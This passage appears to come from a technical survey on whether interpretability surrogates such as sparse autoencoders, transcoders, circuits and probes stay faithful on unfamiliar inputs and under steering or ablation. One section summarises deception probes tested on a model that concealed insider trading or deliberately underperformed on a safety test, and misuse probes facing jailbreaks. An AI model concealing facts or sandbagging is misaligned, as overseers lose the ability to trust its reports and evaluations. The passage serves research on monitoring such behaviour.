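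The result was less clear-cut for a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues had concluded that its output matrix contained about 100 mechanisms. The newer method found a single large one, and the researchers now attribute the earlier answer to a badly chosen setting. They had not been sure beforehand which answer was correct, so this network is a weaker test of the method than one whose mechanisms they had fixed in advance.

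*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The researchers found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 that matter for any one token. Nobody knows the model's true mechanisms, so they could not check the pieces against them and relied on ablation tests.

They also made those tests harsher, for a reason similar to Olah's memorised point. A decomposition could act as a lookup table, with a separate component for every training input that reproduces the model's output on that input alone. Removing all the other components at once would then give a perfect output every time. Leaving some of them in would reveal the problem, because they interfere with the output. Training therefore includes ablations that an optimiser chooses to do the most damage, restricted to components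 marked as unimportant.

The decomposition is only partly robust to such attacks. The researchers measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match and grows as they diverge. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces drastically changes the output. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text only as well as it did after roughly a tenth of its training.

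One case study shows that a sparse explanation can easily pass a weak test. For a prompt where the model must close an angle bracket, the researchers found a circuit of 14 pieces that predicts the bracket correctly when they scale each piece by its estimated importance. The circuit fails completely under adversarial ablation, and the circuits that pass this test are far larger.

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all the model's MLPs at once, their method traded off accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders trained in the standard way. The advantage disappeared when both methods trained on the same objectives, although the transcoders still did worse when the test differed from their training. They also edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning a small add-on with 947 examples balanced the intended change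 against side effects better, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method.

It remains an open question how much robustness to require. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can combine tiny interactions among unused parts into a large effect that would almost never arise otherwise. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations researchers realistically expect to make, on the inputs they care about. A decomposition that met this standard would need new tests before being used for a different kind of ablation or on different text.

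## Language-model surrogates on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually fit surrogates of language models on large samples of web text, but the models also receive company accounts, misspelled questions and attempts to trick them. In these cases, only the inputs are new. Because the models' true mechanisms are unknown, researchers have to compare how well a surrogate does on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

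### Dictionaries that point the wrong way

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, give a geometric reason why SAEs and transcoders should get worse. On any one kind of text, a network's activations are large along a few directions and small along the rest. To find these directions, they compute the matrix

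$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[h\,h^\top\big]$$

where $h$ is the vector that the surrogate has to reproduce. The eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared activation along its direction. The $r$ directions with the largest eigenvalues span what the paper calls the active subspace. Training fits a dictionary to the active subspace of familiar text. If the network uses other directions on unfamiliar text, the dictionary points the wrong way.

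Let $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the matrices that project a vector onto the active subspaces of familiar and unfamiliar text, and let $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ project onto the $r$ strongest directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is the distance

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

which is zero if the two subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are at right angles. Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. For a dictionary that matches familiar text perfectly, so that $\Pi_{\text{dict}} = \Pi_{\text{old}}$, the change in $M$ limits the gap:

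$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{old}}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \rVert_F$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{old}}$ is the difference between the $r$-th eigenvalue of $M_{\text{old}}$ and the next one. The other bound concerns the loss $L$, the mean squared length of whatever a projection discards on unfamiliar text:

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

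where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{new}}$. The middle term is the excess loss, the part that a better choice of directions could have avoided.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and $r = 1$. On familiar text, the mean squared activation is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the dictionary keeps the first axis. On unfamiliar text, the same pattern is rotated by 30 degrees. The best single direction would keep 4 of the total 5 and lose 1. The old direction keeps $4\cos^2 30° + \sin^2 30° = 3.25$ and loses 1.75, so the excess loss is 0.75. The gap is $\sqrt{2}\,\sin 30° \approx 0.71$, its square is 0.5, and both sides of the bound on the excess loss equal $\tfrac{3}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

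The bound on the gap itself is much looser. The change in $M$ has size $3 \times 0.71 = 2.12$, so the bound is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.12 = 1.41$. This is twice the true gap and equals the largest gap possible when $r = 1$, so in this example the bound is uninformative for rotations of 30 degrees or more.

Real dictionaries also differ from the one in the theory. Those that Lim and colleagues trained have 32 times as many directions as the activations have dimensions, which is normally enough to span the whole space. Such a dictionary can reconstruct an activation that lies outside its $r$ strongest directions, so a large gap need not mean a large error.

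The dictionaries also don't match familiar text well. In GPT-2 Small with $r = 64$, the largest possible gap is 11.31, and two random subspaces would be about 10.8 apart. The transcoder's gap rose from 5.89 on familiar text to 9.79 on financial filings, which fits the theory. The SAE's gap was already 9.76 on familiar text, so its strongest directions overlapped little with the network's active ones even before the shift. On the filings, its gap rose only to 10.98.

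### Whether the dictionaries got worse

Lim and colleagues tested their dictionaries on three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages newer than the model's training data, companies' financial filings, and prompts designed to make a model hallucinate. The hallucination prompts, which they call adversarial, were not optimised against the surrogates. Prompts optimised that way would be a much harsher test.

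Their main measure is a normalised form of comprehensiveness. With the surrogate's reconstruction spliced into the network, they record the logit of the target token with all features present ($\ell_0$), without the 32 most important features ($\ell_{-32}$), and without any features ($\ell_\varnothing$):

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{-32}}{|\ell_0 - \ell_\varnothing|}$$

The paper's main results compare the original dictionary with a repaired one on unfamiliar text. That comparison cannot show how much damage the shift did, because it has no score for familiar text. An appendix does give such scores for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, and they change the picture:

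| Transcoder | Familiar text | Newer web pages | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, original | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| GPT-2 Small, repaired | 1.109 | 1.494 | 1.618 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, original | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia-1.4B, repaired | 0.820 | 1.354 | 1.652 | 1.693 |

Five of the six scores for the original transcoders on unfamiliar text are higher than the score on familiar text, and one is lower, although the paper says that explanations generally do not stay faithful under such shifts. The SAE for Pythia-1.4B also lost little faithfulness. Splicing it in changed the cross-entropy by 0.0246 on familiar text and by 0.0216, 0.0170 and 0.0252 on the three kinds of unfamiliar text.

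These comparisons are rough, because some kinds of text are easier to predict and reconstruction errors may do less harm on them. The comprehensiveness score is also hard to interpret when it exceeds 1. Suppose the target's logit is 10 with all features, 4 with none and 1 without the top 32. The score is then 9/6 = 1.5, because the remaining features lower the logit from 4 to 1. A surrogate that scores 1.5 isn't obviously more faithful than one that scores 1. The score also describes the network running on the reconstruction, not the original network.

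### A repair without retraining

The paper's repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, needs only about 2,000 activations from the unfamiliar text. It first rotates the dictionary so that its strongest directions lie in the new active subspace, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. It then refits the decoder to the new activations by least squares, with penalties for moving away from the rotated dictionary or out of the new subspace. The encoder does not change, so every input activates the same features as strongly as before. Both steps have exact formulas. With the settings already chosen, the repair took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small, compared with about 39 minutes to train a new surrogate on the unfamiliar text. For Pythia-1.4B, the repair took 2.9 seconds, compared with about 4 hours for training.

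The repaired dictionaries usually scored better than retrained ones, sometimes by a lot. On the filings, the repaired transcoder for Pythia-1.4B scored 1.652 and the retrained one 0.821. But the repair also raised scores on familiar text, so some of the improvement is unrelated to the shift. Lim and colleagues also chose the repair's settings separately for each kind of text, partly based on comprehensiveness on held-out examples, which favours the repair on that measure.

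The gap does not explain the improvement well. For GPT-2 Small's transcoder on the hallucination prompts, Lim and colleagues tried each step of the repair alone:

| Transcoder | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The transcoder with no gap had the lowest score. Rotation changes what each feature writes, but the encoder still activates the feature under the same conditions as before, so what the feature writes may no longer match what activates it. The proofs are about projection loss, and a small projection loss evidently does not guarantee that the important features are the right ones.

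The one test on a larger model showed much smaller effects. For a public SAE with 131,072 features, fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, the repair raised comprehensiveness on the hallucination prompts from 0.7892 to 0.7936 and reduced the change in cross-entropy from 0.0652 to 0.0602. The repair took about 30 seconds, while fine-tuning the SAE took almost five and a half hours and did slightly worse. Lim and colleagues give no score on familiar text for this model, so it is unknown how much worse the SAE did on the hallucination prompts before the repair.

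A repaired dictionary may also need new labels, because the repair changes what a feature does to the output even though the same texts activate it. On one prompt where the next word is "American", the three selected features of the original transcoder together favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55. After the repair, they favoured nationalities by 1.39. Such reversals seem uncommon. In a test on features for nationalities, first names and professions, the direction of the effect stayed the same in 93% to 96% of cases.

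### Errors that show up in the graph

The local replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* deals with unfamiliar inputs differently, because it adds back whatever the transcoder missed. Researchers use it to draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features and the arrows show how much each one contributes to later features and to the output. The missing pieces appear as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones because the surrogate does not explain how they were computed.

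Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an oddly spelled prompt where error nodes dominate the graph. Suppose features supply 9 of the 10 units of the answer's logit on an ordinary prompt and error nodes supply 1, while on a misspelled version features supply 3 and error nodes 7. The surrogate's output matches the network's in both cases by construction, but a researcher can see from the graph that most of the computation on the misspelled prompt is unexplained.

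An explanation can be wrong even if it has few error nodes. Olah's toy transcoder had almost no error on the point it had memorised, but it computed the answer differently from the layer. A small share of error is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is right, although a large share is a reliable warning.

### Classifying text from SAE features

A practical way to test an SAE is to ask whether its features help detect something researchers care about in text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The unfamiliar inputs were new jailbreaks, which disguised the same intent in different ways. They had reason to expect SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation vector, including ones that correlate with harmful prompts only by chance in the training data. A probe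 limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on such correlations.

The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe on about 20 SAE features fit the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, and these generalised worse too. Restricting the probe to a few features was therefore not the only cause, because the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent that the original activations contained. Partly because of these results, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

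In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes more broadly, on many datasets and under four kinds of difficulty: few training examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and inputs that differ from the training data. In all four, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression on the raw activations. SAEs seemed useful at first for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. They do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

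*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does on the tasks that matter. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a version of this claim, that two SAEs with the same squared error and the same sparsity can preserve different information. Suppose one SAE makes all its errors in the first number of each activation and another makes the same errors in the second number. A probe for harmful intent that reads the first number may fail with the first SAE but works with the second.

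Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with an extra penalty for losing information that linear probes could use. The penalty reduced this loss by about 11% without raising the reconstruction error. When spliced into the network, these SAEs performed about as well on average as ordinary ones on natural text, but worse on sentences where the network has to name the recipient of a gift. Such sentences are rare in natural text, so worse performance on them would barely change the average.

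### Vision models

Results for SAEs seem more favourable in studies of image models. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report that SAE features improve generalisation to unfamiliar images. They trained SAEs on the final-layer output of three image models, using photographs from ImageNet. For each model, they then trained one linear classifier on the model's own output and another on the SAE's features, and tested both on images of the same objects in other styles. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first using the model's output and then using the SAE's features.

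| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 83.2 / 83.8 | 79.7 / 81.9 | 80.1 / 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 / 75.5 | 70.2 / 72.5 | 68.6 / 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 / 63.4 | 53.5 / 53.8 | 28.8 / 25.4 |
| Photographs selected to be hard | 58.2 / 61.8 | 42.1 / 39.6 | 5.0 / 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 / 66.3 | 57.5 / 55.8 | 27.3 / 23.2 |

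For DINOv2, the SAE's features did better than the model's own output on three of the four unfamiliar sets, but almost nine points worse on art. Averaged over the four sets, they did slightly worse for DINOv2 (66.7 against 67.6) and CLIP (55.4 against 55.8), and clearly worse for ResNet. Olson and colleagues also say that more careful tuning might have improved the classifiers trained without SAEs. The results therefore show that SAE features can generalise better on some kinds of unfamiliar image, but not that they have a general advantage. This is closer to the language-model results than the summary suggests.

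An SAE may still help detect unfamiliar inputs. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that familiar and unfamiliar images activate different sets of features. Their detector records the average SAE code for each class of familiar image, then compares a new image's code with the average for the class the network predicts. A poor match suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image drawn at random, the detector rated the unfamiliar one as more unusual 92.4% of the time on one image model, averaged across eight collections of unfamiliar objects and patterns. The best earlier method averaged 89.4%. On the collection most like the familiar images, the detector scored only 72.6%, so it can miss subtle shifts.

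Karmacharya and colleagues also had a vision-language model label each feature based on the 25 familiar images that activated it most. These labels described familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. The labels may be too narrow because they are based only on familiar images. Alternatively, the network itself may represent the unfamiliar image incorrectly, in which case a feature labelled "dog fur" that activates on a carpet might accurately reflect the network's mistake. Checking whether the label matches the image can't distinguish between these explanations.

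### Probes on new topics, formats and lengths

Ordinary probes scored nearly perfectly on new jailbreaks, which shows that a probe can keep working when the format of its inputs changes. Some probes also keep working when the topic changes. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception using simple material, such as responses to instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in more realistic situations, where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chats caused a false alarm, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

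Length can be a bigger obstacle. János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that existing probes for misuse generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones. A probe usually scores each token separately, and these scores have to be combined into one for the whole input. Suppose a probe gives 4 to each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request and −1 to every harmless token, and flags inputs whose average is above zero. If the request comes with 50 harmless tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. If the request is in a document of 10,000 tokens, the average is about −0.98 and the probe misses it, even though the request's tokens get the same scores as before.

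Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch both requests but cause more false alarms on long texts. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a high score by accident, a harmless text causes a false alarm about 1% of the time if it has 100 tokens and about 63% of the time if it has 10,000. A threshold chosen on short texts is therefore too low for long ones, even if the network represents harmful intent the same way in both.

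Kramár and colleagues designed probes that combine the scores in ways that work better on long inputs. The probes also needed more varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns and new jailbreaks. These findings informed the probes that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend pairing a probe with a language model as a second classifier, which requires more compute.

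Of all these surrogates, a probe describes the least about the network, so its failures are easier to find. A developer can label some long conversations and count the probe's mistakes without a theory of what the network is doing. It is harder to tell why the probe made them. The network may represent the property differently on the new inputs, or the probe may have relied on something else that correlated with the property in training, as in the earlier example of three concepts that never all appeared together.

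### Circuits found on one set of prompts

Circuits can be unreliable even on the kind of prompt used to find them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the best-known circuit in a language model, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to", the network should continue with "Ann". Wang and colleagues measured how much higher the network's logit is for the right name than for the wrong one, and reported that the circuit alone recovers 87% of this difference.

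That figure compares two averages over all prompts. Here is how three invented prompts could produce a similar result:

| Prompt | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 300% |
| Average | 3 | 2.67 | 89% |

The circuit recovers 89% of the average difference, but it isn't close to 89% on any single prompt. Averaging the three percentages gives 142%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real circuit. Scores for the middle half of the prompts could span about 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the network's own difference was close to zero. Averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score than comparing the averages. The circuit also did consistently better when the giver's name came before the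 recipient's. Its score would therefore change on a new set of prompts with a different mix of these two word orders, even if each sentence were of a familiar kind.

Miller and colleagues also got very different scores when they changed how they ablated the rest of the network, so the 87% depends on both the circuit and the ablation method. They recommend reporting worst cases as well as averages.

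Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked whether researchers would have found the same circuit from different prompts. They repeated an automated search for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on tasks such as naming the recipient and making a verb agree with its subject. The search estimates how much each connection between components matters and keeps the most important ones. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. Two circuits with 25 connections each, 18 of them shared, have an overlap of 18/32, or 0.56.

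| Change to the prompts | Average overlap of circuits | Prompts on which circuit and network disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. Resampling here means drawing prompts at random with replacement, so each sample repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the originals, which has the effect of a smaller dataset. The figures for paraphrasing also leave out the verb task. These results suggest that much of the instability comes from having too few prompts, and that unfamiliar wording adds less.

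Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to how much a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. When they measured this exactly for GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With that much variation, an average over 100 independent prompts would have a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Much of the instability may therefore come from connections whose importance is close to the cutoff, where a small change in the estimate decides whether the search keeps them. A fast approximation that most researchers use increases the instability, because its estimates often have a standard deviation larger than the mean.

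The search settings also affected which circuits were found. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the search found circuits for naming the recipient that had an overlap of only 0.071. But the circuits for this task had just 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts. Because they were poor surrogates, their differences are weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

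The study also searched for a new circuit each time the prompts changed. An overlap of 0.799 means the search usually finds similar connections for paraphrased prompts. The overlap does not measure how well a circuit found on the original prompts would match the network on the paraphrases, which someone relying on a published circuit needs to know.

### An open model in place of a closed one

Most people cannot inspect the internals of the leading commercial models, so they study open models and hope that the findings carry over. The open model then serves as the surrogate, but it is a whole network that nobody fitted to the closed model. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They compared all eleven using only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, because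 a closed model's programming interface may reveal these. For five open models, they also compared attention patterns and activations.

Their main test uses 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they compute a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". They then delete one sentence of the prompt at a time and record how much the log-odds change. They compare two models by whether the models' answers match and whether the same sentences matter to both. They measure both with $r^2$, the square of the correlation, which is 1 if a straight line perfectly predicts one model's values from the other's.

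Across all pairs of models, the median $r^2$ was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for the effects of deletions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the figure for deletions fell to 0.168. Two models can therefore give similar answers for different reasons, so someone who checked only the answers would overestimate how well one model explains the other.

Part of the difference comes from pooling the two kinds of question. Suppose that two models both have average log-odds of +5 when the right answer is "yes" and −5 when it is "no". Around these averages, each varies with a standard deviation of 2, and the two variations are unrelated. If half the answers are "yes", the correlation over all questions is 25/29, and $r^2$ is 0.74. Yet among questions with the same right answer, one model's log-odds say nothing about the other's. Chlenski and colleagues checked for this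 by separating the questions:

| Questions | Answers, median $r^2$ | Effects of deletions, median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Right answer "yes", both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Right answer "no", both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears once the right answer is held fixed, and it reverses when both models are correct. The original abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring insights about mechanisms. The last two rows are evidence against "necessary", because the models there agree fairly well about which sentences matter even though their log-odds match poorly. The later version drops this claim and warns that the pooled figure partly reflects agreement on the answer.

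Similarity on one internal measure was also not good evidence that two models work alike. Among the open models, attention patterns were very similar, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904, but they predicted almost nothing about which deletions would change another model's answer (0.002). Deleting a sentence also moved different models' activations by similar amounts (0.843), but the alignment of that movement with the direction that separates "yes" from "no" was much less similar across models (0.201).

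Some substitutions worked much better than others. The two most similar models, both 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, reached 0.956 for answers and 0.826 for deletions. An open model can also help predict what matters to a closed model from a different family, at least on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question. On the remaining questions, it was right 47% of the time. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident in its answer, as measured by how far its log-odds were from zero, did not raise the success rate.

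## Tests of whether surrogates predict the effects of steering and ablation

Steering and ablation put a network into a state that a researcher chose, and a useful surrogate should predict what the network does next. We can test this by using the surrogate to predict an intervention's effect, making the same intervention in the network, and comparing the prediction with the result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses an example from Anthropic to explain why this check is partly independent of the surrogate. An attribution graph contained a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the predicted change would probably not have appeared.

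### Removing a feature that writes to several layers

Ameisen and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of this kind on their cross-layer transcoders, where even a simple ablation is complicated. Suppose a feature writes 2 units to the MLP output of layer 3 and 1 unit to that of layer 4, and that in the real network, the layer-4 MLP produces its 1 unit in response to the 2 units from layer 3. If we subtract 2 units at layer 3 and let the network run, the layer-4 output falls by 1 without any intervention there. Subtracting the feature's 1 unit at layer 4 as well would remove the same unit twice.

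Their solution is constrained patching. The researcher picks a range of layers, takes the MLP outputs from an ordinary run, subtracts the feature's contribution from each, and holds the results fixed. The MLPs after the range respond normally, while attention patterns stay as they were in the ordinary run. This avoids double counting, but it also blocks indirect effects inside the range. Ending the range early omits some of the feature's output, but extending it blocks later steps that the researcher wants to observe.

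The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the transcoder's features layer by layer inside the range so that they respond to the change. This includes knock-on effects only as the surrogate represents them, and errors build up as activations pass repeatedly through the encoder and decoder. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

### Influence and ablation

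To get predictions from a graph, they calculate how much each node influences every other node. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths between two nodes. A path's strength is the product of its edges. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the matrix of influences is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

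They then ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much later features changed in the original network. Influence had an average Spearman correlation (which compares only rankings) of 0.72 with the size of the change. Influence was also better than direct edges or a feature's activation at predicting how much an ablation would change the network's output.

A correlation of 0.72 is useful for deciding which features to investigate, but it doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, or how large it is. Suppose feature Q has an activation of 4, of which 3 comes from feature P and 1 from a word in the prompt. Q adds 2 to the answer's logit, and P directly subtracts 2. P's influence on the logit is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, while Q's is 0.5. But ablating P removes the −2 along with three quarters of Q's +2, so the logit rises by only 0.5, whereas ablating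 Q lowers it by 2. Influence therefore ranks P above Q although ablating Q has the larger effect, even if the graph describes the network perfectly.

Some of the agreement was also almost inevitable. Once attention is frozen, one feature's direct effect on another depends only on fixed weights, so an experiment is nearly certain to confirm it. If the patching range ends at the layer that the second feature reads from, confirmation is guaranteed. For example, if the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the answer's logit, then suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, and only the effects on C and the answer test the surrogate.

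Freezing attention also hides any effect that works by changing which tokens the network attends to. A feature that matters only because it redirects attention would have no effect in these experiments, even if it matters a lot in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph shows the model copying the letter "B" from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

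In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a related test without freezing attention in the network. They built 86 attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and ablated features one at a time in the original model. In each graph, they compared predicted and actual effects for the 870 ordered pairs among the 30 most influential features. The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain features of the image and 0.55 for graphs that explain features of the text prompt. Two other image generators averaged 0.62 and 0.58. Pairs with similar predicted effects could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The 86 graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, so they may not be typical.

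### Disturbing the surrogate and the network together

A stricter test makes the same disturbance in the local replacement model and the network, then compares their activations at every later layer. Without a disturbance, the two match exactly by construction. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed one token position at a time in three ways:

- They added a feature's encoder direction, to which the surrogate is especially sensitive.
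- They added a random direction, which may be one that the network hardly uses.
- They changed a feature in an earlier layer, which they consider the closest to what happens on ordinary inputs.

For each model, they subtracted the activations of an undisturbed run to get the net perturbation:

$$\delta = x_{\text{disturbed}} - x_{\text{undisturbed}}$$

One layer after the disturbance, the net perturbations of the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so these figures are consistent with the surrogate getting the size of the effect about right and its direction wrong by about 37 degrees. In a more detailed breakdown for the largest dictionary, the cosine similarity was roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

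Predictions of an intervention's effects get worse with every further layer. The error in direction grows gradually, but the error in size can become very large. Larger dictionaries had worse errors in size and slightly worse errors in direction, even though they reconstruct ordinary activations better. A developer who chose among these transcoders by reconstruction error alone could therefore pick one that predicts the effects of interventions less well. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer later, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest ones.

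The team that built the surrogate published these results itself, although they were unflattering. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, found no standalone audit of the faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs.

### Why coarse steering works anyway

Despite these errors, many of the steering experiments by Ameisen and colleagues had the expected effect. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model should by the same logic have added 6 and 6 and given a last digit of 2, but it answered 91. The graph correctly predicted both times that only the last digit would change, but the exact digit was as expected only in the first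 case.

Coarse predictions are easier partly because researchers usually steer groups of similar features and look at the total effect on other groups. Suppose a graph predicts that four later features will fall by 4, 3, 2 and 1. When the experiment is run, the first, second and fourth fall by 1, 5 and 3, and the third rises by 1. Every prediction is wrong, but the net fall is 8, close to the predicted 10, so the experiment looks like a success.

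Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers as the end of the patching range and reported the one with the largest effect. If suppressing an irrelevant feature had a 20% chance of noticeably lowering the answer's logit at any given layer, and ten layers behaved independently, at least one would show an effect 89% of the time. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the real chance would be lower. Suppressing irrelevant features and picking the layer in the same way would show how much this selection affects the results.

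They acknowledge that this validation is "very coarse". Ideally, they write, a graph would accurately predict how perturbing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. Their surrogate predicts these effects reasonably well a few layers ahead and much worse many layers ahead.

### The size of the push

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little, so Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to see a meaningful effect. In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Setting the feature for "say a word with A as its second letter" to −1 times its original value had a minor effect on the answer, and setting it to −5 times had a clear effect. When they added a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets.

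They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Suppose the network carries 10 units of information about the word "Analytics" and the transcoder's features account for 5. Setting the features to zero leaves 5 units, but setting them to −1 times their value leaves none. If so, a negative multiple makes up for what the surrogate missed. However, a large enough intervention may also change the output by putting the network in a state it never normally reaches, and a change in the answer doesn't show which explanation is correct.

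Large pushes are also where the surrogate's approximations are worst. A transformer rescales each vector by its size before a layer reads it, but the local replacement model keeps using the size from the undisturbed run. Suppose the original vector has length 5, the network divides by length, and we add a push at right angles to it:

| Length of push | Predicted push after rescaling | Actual push after rescaling |
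|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 2.40 | 0.92 |

With the longest push, the vector's actual length grows from 5 to 13, so the surrogate overestimates the push by a factor of 2.6. Ameisen and colleagues think the missing rescaling may be why their surrogate gets the size of effects so wrong. The missing rescaling matters less for small pushes, so their effects are easier to predict, but such pushes may not change the output enough to test anything.

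A surrogate reliably predicts the effects of small steering changes only if its slopes also match the network's, meaning that its outputs change with its inputs at the same rate. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, mainly the features that were near-copies of single neurons met this condition. The other features were also less reproducible. When the researchers retrained a transcoder with about 32,000 features from a different random start, only about 9,800 features had a close match, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of neurons. A prediction about steering one of the other features may therefore depend on the random start.

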